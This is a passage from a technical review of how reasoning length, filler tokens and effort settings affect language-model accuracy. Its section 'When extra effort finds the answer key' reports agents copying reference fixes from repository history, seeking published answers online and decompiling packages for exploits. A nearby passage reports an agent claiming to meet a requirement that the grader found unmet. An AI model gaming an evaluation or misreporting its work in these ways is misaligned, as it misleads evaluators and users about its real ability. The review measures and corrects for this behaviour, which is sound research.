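By 2026 this had changed. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had no special training with filler. The prompts included five examples with filler, and the models had to answer without writing any reasoning. The table gives the percentage correct without filler and with it:

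| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add a given number | 54 → 72 | not tested |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Recall a name and pick out a letter | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences worked less well. Filler placed before the question did not help. Filler also improved Kimi K2.5, which has had reasoning training, from 31% to 46% on the equations with its written reasoning switched off.

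The dots could help with the equations even though each value depends on the one before, because the chain has only about four steps, which fit easily within 60 layers. Brauer and colleagues read the intermediate values from the models' internal states and found them spread across the dots, in the same order by layer as when the model answers immediately. This looked more like one ordinary forward pass with extra room for computation than like a written derivation, though the comparison covered only one task.

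They also showed that the model uses what it computes at the dots. When they copied the model's internal state at the dots from one problem into another, the first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of answers to the second problem.

Results vary more across models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), 13 models answered arithmetic problems immediately, with or without the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both gained 11 points on multi-step arithmetic, but on four-digit multiplication Opus 4.5 gained 10 and Gemini gained 1. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 2 points on multi-step arithmetic and gained 7 on multiplication, and Qwen3-235B lost slightly on both. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, 30 points on multi-step arithmetic, but its interface doesn't let researchers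 insert the filler themselves, which may have biased that result.

Filler can improve accuracy even when the model doesn't use it to compute anything about the question. In one multiplication test on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from attending to the question, and the gain remained. The extra text may have changed how attention was distributed. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), which used smaller models on multiple-choice questions, found that the effect depended on the symbol. Periods or line breaks worked best for one model, while more than 64 padding symbols severely reduced accuracy in all but one model.

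These experiments show that blank tokens can help, but they offer little support for explaining scaling curves by token count alone. In the tests by Brauer and colleagues, the benefit levelled off and then shrank at very long filler lengths, whereas the accuracy of reasoning models can keep rising over thousands of tokens. Baherwani and colleagues also note that their gains are small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems.

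### Two traces with the same plan

Filler is an extreme case, since ordinary reasoning text always has some content. Wang and Reid used natural traces from 25 models to test how length affects accuracy. They sampled each model many times on the same question and paired a shorter trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden so that it couldn't compare the answers. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rechecked 6,065 pairs, including every pair in which only one trace was right.

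The table gives the accuracy of the longer traces minus that of the shorter ones on MATH-500, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Model family | Models | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models distilled from R1 | 5 | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | 13 (14 for the second judge) | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models without reasoning training | 5 | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

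Longer traces helped only the first family, and only a little. Models that other developers trained from the same base on traces from the same teacher showed no benefit, so the cause seems to lie in the particular weights that DeepSeek released. Extra length therefore appears to do little good when the plan stays the same. It also doesn't do the harm suggested by the negative correlation between length and accuracy in Qwen3-4B's raw samples, which disappeared among matched pairs.

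Length mattered more on GSM8K for some models. The longer traces were more accurate by 7.9 points for Mistral-7B, and by 4.6 points for both a very small Qwen3 model with its reasoning switched off and DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter distilled model.

Wang and Reid then looked at what the extra tokens contained. A labeller that didn't know which answers were right tagged the additional material in each longer trace. Restating or elaborating on a point was no more common when the longer trace was right and the shorter one wrong than when the reverse was true. Checking was more common when the longer trace was right, both for DeepSeek's distilled models and for the other reasoning models. In DeepSeek's models, substituting an answer back into the problem was also more common when the longer trace was right. Two word-frequency analyses, which used no language model, gave similar results. These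 findings are correlational and don't show whether checking causes the gains from training.

### The same content in more words

The second design changed the wording directly. Wang and Reid took traces from four models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and had a language model write a terse and a wordy version of each, keeping the calculations the same. A step might read "6 + 8 = 14" in the terse version and be a sentence about starting with six toys and getting eight more in the wordy one. They then replaced the numbers with a placeholder, so that the model being tested couldn't copy the result, and had it complete the sentence "The answer is".

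The wordy versions usually helped a little. They did better in 25 of the 32 combinations of eight benchmarks and four models, according to at least one of two methods for checking that the content matched. When a language model did the checking, typical gains were 1 to 4 points, and many of the intervals included zero. With an algorithmic check on the arithmetic benchmarks, the estimates were three to four times larger. A few results were far outside this range, including a gain of 27.6 points for OLMo-2-7B on a letter-joining task and a loss of 20.6 points for Qwen3-30B on a coin-flip task.

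The effect also depended on who wrote the wordy version. In 18 comparisons, a model's own rewrites and those by Qwen3-32B had effects in different directions, and the effect was larger with Qwen3-32B's rewrites in 14 of them. Wang and Reid take this as a sign that the quality of the prose matters, though Qwen3-32B's wordy rewrites were also typically 17% to 45% longer.

The benefit of wordiness roughly tripled when the researchers replaced every number with the same symbol. They argue that the prose must be useful, since it can't be helping by exposing numbers to copy. That seems right, but it also weakens the claim that the two versions have the same content. With the numbers removed from "6 + 8 = 14", a reader can tell only that something plus something equals something. From the wordy sentence, a reader can still tell that the quantities are toys and that someone acquired more of them.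 The wordy version therefore gives the model more information as well as more tokens.

A separate experiment gives a cleaner test of length. Wang and Reid started from correct solutions to GSM8K problems and had them written out at several lengths. They also padded the shortest version, about 19 words, with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The table compares this padded version, at about 119 words, with the short version and with a full explanation of about 139 words. All figures are differences in percentage points:

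| Model | Padded minus short | Full explanation minus padded |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Padding made little difference and slightly lowered accuracy in three of the six models, while the full explanation did better than padding in all six. Wang and Reid conclude that padding recovers none of the benefit of longer reasoning. This slightly overstates the result for Mistral-7B, where padding gave about a sixth of the gain from the full explanation. But the 19-word solution alone raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly. Replacing one correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points, further evidence that the models use what the text says.

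Filler didn't help here, but that doesn't contradict the gains Brauer and colleagues found. Wang and Reid added filler to a solution that already contained most of the working, so the model had less left to compute. They also used much smaller models, which may not be able to use filler at all.

### What a fixed plan leaves out

Wang and Reid's two designs make a good case that length alone doesn't improve accuracy, at least for small and medium-sized models on mathematics. But the designs can't detect any gain from switching to a better plan, and that gain could be large.

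Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first with a small budget and then with a large one. On 80 of them, it follows the same plan and gets 56 right both times. On the other 20, its first plan fails. With the small budget it gets all 20 wrong, but with the large one it tries a second plan and gets 10 right. The larger budget raises accuracy from 56% to 66%. A comparison limited to traces with the same plan would exclude those 20 questions and show no effect.

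The pooled averages may also hide larger effects on the few MATH-500 questions that small reasoning models get right only some of the time. If only one pair in ten could differ, an average gain of 2 points would be a gain of 20 points among those pairs.

Wang and Reid didn't assign the lengths at random in the first design, so some traces may still be longer because the calculation went badly, which could mask a real benefit. The natural variation in length is also limited, so we can't infer from the near-zero result what would happen if a model had ten times its usual budget.

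The evidence suggests that adding words to a fixed line of reasoning does little to improve accuracy, but a larger token budget can still help if the model uses it for new work. The theorems support this, because a long serial calculation needs many tokens, and each must carry a useful result.

### Tokens as a measure of computation

All these studies count visible tokens, which measure computation only roughly. A larger model does more arithmetic for each token, and some designs can do more serial steps without producing more tokens. A looped transformer, for example, runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. According to *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey of such models, looping adds depth, whereas blank tokens add only workspace. Two models could therefore produce traces of the same length using very different numbers of serial steps.

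Tokens within one trace also differ in how much the later layers revise the model's prediction, even though every token passes through the same number of layers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) looked at which next token a model would predict at each layer. For some tokens the prediction settles early, while for others it keeps changing until the late layers. The share of late-settling tokens correlated strongly with accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks, in models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families.

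Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out any reasoning first. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, with reasoning switched off and no filler, GPT-5.2 solved 23% of the multi-step arithmetic problems and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%. A chart of accuracy against reasoning tokens would show both results at zero tokens.

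## What effort settings change in deployed models

Users of commercial reasoning models choose an effort setting, such as low, high or max, but usually can't set the exact length or wording of a trace. The weights are the same at every setting, but how the model responds to each one depends on its training.

### How developers train an effort setting

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the training in detail. A line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, states a reasoning effort from 1 to 100. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each problem several times at each of several effort levels, and the reward for an answer includes a penalty for length:

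$$r^{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

In these formulas, $b$ is the effort level and $\ell$ is the length of the reasoning in tokens. Dividing $\ell$ by a fixed length, $L_{\text{norm}}$, puts it on a standard scale, and the penalty for any answer is at most $C_{\max}$. The penalty rate $k(b)$ is $k_0$ at the lowest effort level used in training, $b_{\min}$, and falls by about 63% each time $b$ rises by $\tau$.

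The algorithm compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem at the same effort level. The model therefore learns, for each level, the behaviour that earns the most reward under that level's penalty.

Suppose the penalty for 1,000 tokens is 0.10 at effort 50, and $\tau$ is 25. The penalty is then 0.037 at effort 75 and 0.014 at effort 100. If checking an answer takes 1,000 tokens and makes a correct answer 5 percentage points more likely, the check adds 0.05 to the expected reward. At effort 50 it costs more than it earns, so training discourages it. At 75 and 100 it earns more than it costs, so training encourages it. (These numbers are invented.)

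DeepSeek's public service offers low, high and max settings, which correspond to effort values of 50, 75 and 100. Moving from low to max changes one number in the prompt, but it is a compound treatment, an intervention that changes several things at once. The reasoning trace gets longer, and the model may also check its work more, use more tools or stop at a different point.

Settings with the same name can work differently in different models. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, while Qwen3 enforces its thinking budgets by interrupting the model's reasoning. Raising Qwen3's budget is therefore similar to raising the cap in a budget-forcing experiment. Kimi K3's training penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget set for each problem, and in agent tasks that budget also covered the text of tool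 calls.

The effort curve also depends on how far training has gone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, plots scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, for four checkpoints. Reinforcement learning raised the score for a given number of tokens and extended the range of effort over which the score kept rising. At the last checkpoint, the score rose up to an effort value of 512, where it reached 41%. The model therefore benefited more from a larger budget after more training, though Reflection added harder software tasks shortly before the last checkpoint, which may explain part of the change.

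### Eight models on the same tasks

Sun and colleagues ran the broadest test of effort settings so far. They used four proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 5 and the three sizes of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna) and four open-weight ones (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). For each model they changed the setting and kept the tasks, prompts and agent software the same.

Two of the benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, require a single response per attempt. Sun and colleagues ran ten attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems and four at each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The other two benchmarks test agents. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro has tasks that involve fixing problems in real code repositories. To save money, Sun and colleagues used 44 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks and ran every agent task once per setting.

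Higher settings usually raised the average score. Luna's score rose from 75.7% at low to 96.7% at extra high on AIME, and from 49.4% to 70.8% on Terminal-Bench. But scores didn't always rise with the setting. Kimi K3 scored 77.5% on Terminal-Bench at low, 80.9% at high and 73.0% at max, and Claude Sonnet 5 did better on AIME with reasoning switched off (79.7%) than at low (72.3%).

### Tasks gained and lost

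An average can also hide changes in which tasks a model solves. When Sol went from high to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. On GPQA, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium than at low, even though it no longer solved five that it had solved at low. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed some tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest.

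These losses don't show that more effort made any particular task harder. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task at either effort setting will solve it at the lower setting and fail it at the higher one a quarter of the time.

Sun and colleagues checked this with published DeepSWE results for five of the models, which include four runs of each of 113 tasks at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower setting and failed all four times at the higher one. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and extra high. But even under this stricter rule, chance can produce many losses. A task with a constant 20% success rate has a 59% chance of at least one success in four runs and a 41% chance of four failures, so it would count as lost about 24% of the time. Sun and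 colleagues concluded that the losses occurred "at rates comparable to chance", and they describe them as observed reversals rather than real declines.

The same problem affects their practical advice, which is to start at the lowest setting and retry at the highest only after a failed check. This approach matched or beat always using the highest setting for every model and benchmark, but that was guaranteed because a task counts as solved if either attempt succeeds. The DeepSWE data allow a fairer comparison, in which every strategy gets two attempts. Sol solved 59.6% of tasks with two attempts at low effort, at an average cost of $1.69 per task, 76.8% with low then extra high ($3.80), and 79.9% with two at extra high ($6.04). The higher setting therefore improved results beyond what a second attempt alone achieved, and the mixed approach got most of that improvement for less money.

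### More calls and more checking

Sun and colleagues compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every setting. On these tasks, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. Sol's average cost on SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high.

Much of that increase came from processing the same input repeatedly rather than from longer reasoning. Sol made 14.7 model calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at extra high, and each call processes the accumulated history again. Charges for this input rose from $0.17 to $0.60, accounting for 44% of the total increase. Switching reasoning off can also raise the number of calls and the cost. In one comparison, Luna made 21.5 calls per task with no reasoning and 5.4 at low, and cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning. A curve plotted against cost therefore combines the cost of reasoning with the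 cost of reprocessing the history, and the "none" setting may not be the cheapest.

The agents also divided their work differently at different effort settings. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of agent runs, using a published classification of agent behaviour. Evaluation's share of the labelled text changed the most between the lowest and highest settings.

On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked their work more at the higher effort setting, whether they passed a task at both settings or failed it at both. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 6.6 to 12.3 checks on tasks it passed both times and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed both times. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that extra checking need not change the result. That holds for these tasks because the comparison includes only tasks whose result stayed the same. Any failures that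 extra checking turned into passes would be among the excluded tasks.

Some checks also tested the wrong thing. In one Terminal-Bench task, Sol's low-effort run passed, but its run at the highest setting failed the grader's check of a numerical requirement that Sol had reported meeting.

### When extra effort finds the answer key

The clearest change in strategy appeared on SWE-Bench Pro. Each task gives the agent a copy of a repository from before a known problem was fixed. In the original version of the benchmark, the repository can still contain the project's later history, including the fix, so an agent that searches the history can copy the reference solution.

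Sol read the reference fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high. Its solve rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3% over the same range. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked network access except to approved package registries. With these changes, Sol solved 59.1% of tasks at both low and extra high effort. It still looked for published answers online, on 9.1% of tasks at low and 68.2% at extra high, but the restrictions blocked these attempts.

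The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 44, at each model's lowest setting with reasoning switched on and at its highest tested setting:

| Model | Original, lowest | Original, highest | Corrected, lowest | Corrected, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 | 37 | 21 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 32 | 22 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 | 34 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 35 | 25 | 22 |
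| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 31 | 24 | 19 |
| Inkling | 8 | 29 | 11 | 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 29 | 41 | 24 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26 | 37 | 24 | 32 |

The average gain from the higher setting was about 26 percentage points in the original environment and 8 in the corrected one. At the highest setting, all eight models solved fewer tasks after the correction, and the drop was statistically significant for five of them.

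An agent's score can rise with effort without any improvement in problem solving if the agent finds more published answers at higher effort. Suppose an agent can solve 55% of tasks on its own at every effort setting. At low effort it also finds the published fix for 10% of the tasks it can't solve, and at high effort it finds the fix for 60% of them. Its score rises from 59.5% to 82%. A company that uses the agent on new bugs, which have no published fix, would get 55% at either setting.

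Sol read the official fix on 33 tasks at extra high but solved only eight fewer tasks once the fix was removed, so it did not always need the fix when it read it. In one run, Sol had already done the same work that was enough to solve the task at the lowest setting. It then found the official fix, copied it over its own file, and confirmed that the two matched exactly. That run cost $1.00, compared with $0.19 for the run without reasoning.

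The correction may also understate the value of effort, because it blocks legitimate searches, such as those for online documentation, along with searches for the answer. The benchmark also penalises expensive settings more by counting any run that costs over $5 as a failure. With 44 tasks and one run each, a gap of two or three tasks is little evidence of a real difference. Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling still gained 7, 8 and 13 tasks from more effort after the correction, so looking up answers doesn't explain all of the improvement.

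Models can still find shortcuts after the history is removed. In its own coding evaluations of V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek removed the history, deleted leftover build files and restricted internet access, but it still saw the model look for exploits. In CyberGym, a security benchmark, for example, the model decompiled core packages of the Ubuntu operating system to find the vulnerabilities.

### Comparing models and comparing settings

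The trend across many models can be the opposite of what happens when one model's effort setting changes. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 600 computer tasks. In each task, an agent receives conflicting reports from other agents and has to check them against evidence such as screenshots, and often it has to repair the system too. Most of the tested agents were limited to 20 steps, each a single tool call.

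Across ten models at high effort, those that used more reasoning tokens per task tended to pass fewer tasks (correlation −0.697). But when Lai and colleagues raised each model's effort from low to high, five of the ten improved significantly, four didn't change significantly, and one got worse.

The ten models in the correlation differ in much more than the length of their reasoning. Four are Gemini models, which spent 72% to 91% of their output on reasoning at high effort. The Claude and GPT models spent 9% to 57% and mostly passed more tasks, so the correlation partly reflects differences between developers. Lai and colleagues showed that it holds when they leave out any one model, but that doesn't rule out a difference between whole families.

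The table gives results for five of the models, all in percent:

| Model | Passed, low | Passed, medium | Passed, high | Ran out of steps, low | Ran out of steps, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 4.7 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.5 | 21.5 | 20.3 | 3.0 | 40.7 |
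| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 38.7 | 89.2 |

Only Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse at the higher effort setting. Lai and colleagues attribute this to reasoning loops that crowd out useful actions. The step limit counts tool calls, not tokens, so long reasoning can't exhaust it directly. The agent has to make more calls, and their analysis of its runs found that it reread files and repeated commands. At the higher setting, these extra calls used up the step limit and caused the failures.

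With 40 steps instead of 20, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 13.0% at high effort, and Gemini 3.7 Flash went from 20.3% to 27.2%. Lai and colleagues didn't test the low settings with 40 steps, so we don't know whether higher effort would have helped these models under a looser limit. Gemini 3.7 Flash's flat effort curve may therefore be a product of the 20-step limit. (Experiments that vary an agent's total budget raise further problems of their own.)

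*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that higher effort can increase or decrease accuracy on a task with no tools. A model sees seven images from inside a simulated physical apparatus and has to work out which hidden controls someone operated at each of six steps. An answer counts as correct only if all six steps are right. On 200 such questions, going from low to high effort raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

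Lin and colleagues kept the prompts, images and initial output limits the same for each model. A fixed output limit could hurt a setting that writes more before answering, although some runs got a further call to complete their answer. The effect also varied by apparatus for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on one with driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on one that shows stress in transparent material. Each apparatus had only ten questions, so the fall of two correct answers could easily be chance. The pendulum gain of six is less likely to be.

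### What an effort curve identifies

An effort curve estimates how much a model's score on a given set of tasks changes when a user selects a higher effort setting, along with everything else that setting changes. This is the right measure for someone deciding which setting to pay for, as long as the test resembles their work. Sol's curve on SWE-Bench Pro shows how much that condition matters, since the same change of setting raised its score by 16 points with the reference fixes available and by nothing without them.

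The curve doesn't show how much extra tokens alone improve accuracy, because at higher settings the agents in these studies also checked more, made more calls and searched for existing answers. Using the setting as an instrument for the token count would fail for the same reason. A better test would run both the high and low settings under the same set of token limits. Comparing the settings at one limit would show the effect of the learned mode, and comparing the limits at one setting would show the effect of the budget.

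The curve also ends at the highest setting. On DeepSeek's scale, for example, an effort value of 150 is outside the range the model trained on, so a user willing to spend more has no higher setting to choose.

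## Whether checking and backtracking cause the gains from training

Agents check their work more at higher effort settings, but that doesn't show that checking makes them more accurate. A more direct test is to give a model the habit of checking before reinforcement learning, and compare how much it learns with and without the habit. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, ran this test on two small models playing a number game.

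### The Countdown experiment

In Countdown, the player gets a few numbers and has to reach a target using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. If the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial and error.

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the game in the same way, using 250 steps of PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. A right answer earned a reward of 1, with a bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting, and responses were limited to 1,024 tokens. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy climbed. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

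To explain the gap, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' traces:

- verification, which compares a result with what the problem requires ("8 × 35 is 280, which is too high")
- backtracking, which abandons an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, which picks an intermediate target
- backward chaining, which works from the target back to the starting numbers

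Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviours far more often than Llama did. It also showed them more often than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which rarely backtracked.

Two models from different companies differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues next changed the behaviours directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write traces for 1,200 Countdown games and instructed it to use only certain behaviours. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of these traces, a step they call priming, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. The five sets of behavioural traces covered backtracking alone, backtracking with each of the other three behaviours, and all four together. Llama primed with these behaviours matched or exceeded Qwen.

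This is probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. Suppose a model backtracks in 2% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 30% of the time, compared with 10% for the rest. If each round of training made the model's attempts resemble its last round of successes, backtracking would appear in 6% of attempts after one round, 16% after two and 36% after three. A model that never backtracks would stay at zero. Real training is more complicated than this example. When a model had been primed with all four behaviours, training strengthened backtracking and verification, while subgoal setting and backward chaining faded.

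### Placeholder traces and wrong answers

Priming also made Llama write more, so the extra tokens could have caused the gain. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues primed it with two kinds of empty trace, one padded with placeholder tokens to the length of the traces that showed all four behaviours. They also primed it with traces that showed the right behaviours but reached only wrong answers.

| Content of the priming traces | Llama's accuracy after reinforcement learning |
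|---|---|
| No priming | About 30% |
| Empty trace | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder tokens, matched for length | About 30–35% |
| All four behaviours | Matched or exceeded Qwen's 60% or so |
| All four behaviours, wrong answers only | Same as with the unfiltered traces |

The length-matched control is the most important result for separating behaviour from compute. Llama was primed with empty traces as long as the behavioural ones and learned no more than it had without priming. The same traces harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had started with. The wrong-answer set makes it unlikely that priming worked by teaching Llama solutions.

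The controls don't show that the gains come from these four behaviours in particular. A row of placeholders contains no arithmetic, whereas a trace with a wrong answer can still contain correct sums and a sensible search. A sharper control would use equally long traces of ordinary calculation with no checking or backtracking. Every behavioural set included backtracking, so we don't know whether verification alone would have been enough.

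A second experiment comes closer to the sharper control. Gandhi and colleagues sorted mathematical web pages by whether they showed the behaviours, and had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite both groups as questions with worked reasoning. They then trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other before reinforcement learning. Llama again performed about as well as Qwen when it had first trained on the behaviour-rich text, but improved little when it had trained on the behaviour-poor text. Both texts contained real mathematics in the same format, though they may have differed in other ways because they came from different pages.

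The bigger doubt is how far the result generalises beyond Countdown. Countdown is solved almost entirely by trial and error, so a model that can't abandon a failed attempt is at a serious disadvantage. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes related work by Cai and colleagues in which problems with larger search spaces needed fine-tuning data with more backtracking. A proof or a physics problem that depends on choosing the right principle might need much less backtracking.

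### Reflection in models before and after training

Qwen's head start fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that nearly all the base models they tested already reflect on their own work. Reinforcement learning then usually makes such behaviour more common. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the share of reasoning steps showing one of the four behaviours rose from about 11% to 17% during training, and verification rose from 5.3% to 8.1%. The paper notes that these figures don't establish a causal mechanism. Rewarding the final answer reinforces everything in a successful trace, including habits that didn't contribute to the answer.

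Liu and colleagues also tested whether R1-Zero's responses are more often correct when they contain reflection. They took questions on which the model had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with reflection to those without. On nearly half the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate.

That means they were more accurate on slightly more than half of the questions, which is close to no relationship in either direction. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because reflection, like a long trace, may be a sign that an attempt is already going badly.

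### How GRPO lengthens wrong answers

Some of the growth in trace length may come from GRPO's division by token count rather than from useful behaviour, and the effect is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem, two right and two wrong. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The table shows how strongly the update pushes each token up or down in probability, first with GRPO's division and then with the same divisor of 1,000 for every attempt:

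| Attempt | Tokens | Push per token, GRPO | Push per token, fixed divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 500 | +0.0020 | +0.0010 |
| Right, long | 2,000 | +0.0005 | +0.0010 |
| Wrong, short | 500 | −0.0020 | −0.0010 |
| Wrong, long | 2,000 | −0.0005 | −0.0010 |

GRPO encourages each token of the short right answer four times as strongly as each token of the long one, and discourages each token of the short wrong answer four times as strongly as each token of the long wrong one. Right answers therefore tend to get shorter and wrong ones longer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* points out that whether responses get longer or shorter overall depends on accuracy, so a model that fails most of its problems will tend to write more. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) similarly found that, with a simpler training method, learning from both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs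 than learning from right ones alone.

Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues' corrected version of GRPO, uses a fixed divisor. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. By November 2026, the practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) listed Dr. GRPO among the named fixes for GRPO.

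The bias accounts for only part of the growth in length. Liu and colleagues compared the two versions of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and responses lengthened under both as the reward rose. Once progress slowed, responses kept getting longer only under ordinary GRPO.

Their measurements of R1-Zero support the same conclusion. Its right answers averaged 4,965 characters, up from 621 for its base model, and its wrong answers averaged 8,206, up from 1,039. Both grew about eightfold. The bias alone should have made right answers shorter, so something else must have lengthened them. Some of the growth may come from harder questions that only the trained model gets right. The model may also have learned to write more on wrong attempts and carried that habit over to right ones.

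The bias doesn't undermine the Countdown result either. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several popular PPO implementations, including verl, the library that Gandhi and colleagues used. This division may have lengthened their models' responses, but it applied to both primed and unprimed models, so it can't easily explain why only some of them improved.

Length and accuracy can diverge even more sharply when models are fine-tuned on written examples. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports one run in which responses to coding problems grew from 987 tokens to about 14,600 between steps 10 and 20, while accuracy fell from 38.4% to 14.8%. Later checkpoints gave shorter, more accurate responses.

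### Checks that confirm the first answer

A model can also check its work without changing its answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to mark every point in a trace where a candidate answer appeared, and human raters judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. They counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

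More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because a model that is already right has nothing to correct. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing therefore corrected a net of at most about a fifth of the 19.1% of answers that would have been wrong, and used roughly 40% more tokens.

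Reinforcement learning didn't make this kind of correction much better. Kang and colleagues compared two MiroMind models before and after training:

| Model | Gain from more accurate first answers (points) | Gain from later reflection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MiroMind-M1, 7B | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| MiroMind-M1, 32B | 4.6 | 0.3 |

These numbers are strong evidence that the gains don't come from double-checking a finished answer. They provide much less evidence about backtracking, because any failed approach a model abandons before its first candidate answer counts as part of the first try. In Countdown, nearly all the useful backtracking happens before that first answer.

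Kang and colleagues also found that reflection in training data improves what a model learns. They cut training traces at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then fine-tuned two models on each version, using 28 million tokens every time. Models trained on the sixth-answer version were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the first-answer version, even though their data covered only about half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3. The researchers suggest that the longer traces may help because they show several routes to the same solution.

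Kang and colleagues varied the share of problems in the training data whose reflections successfully corrected a mistake from 0% to 100%. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points with no trend, and the models became no better at fixing wrong answers. This resembles the wrong-answer result in Countdown, where the form of the reasoning in the examples mattered regardless of whether it succeeded.

### Adding checks directly

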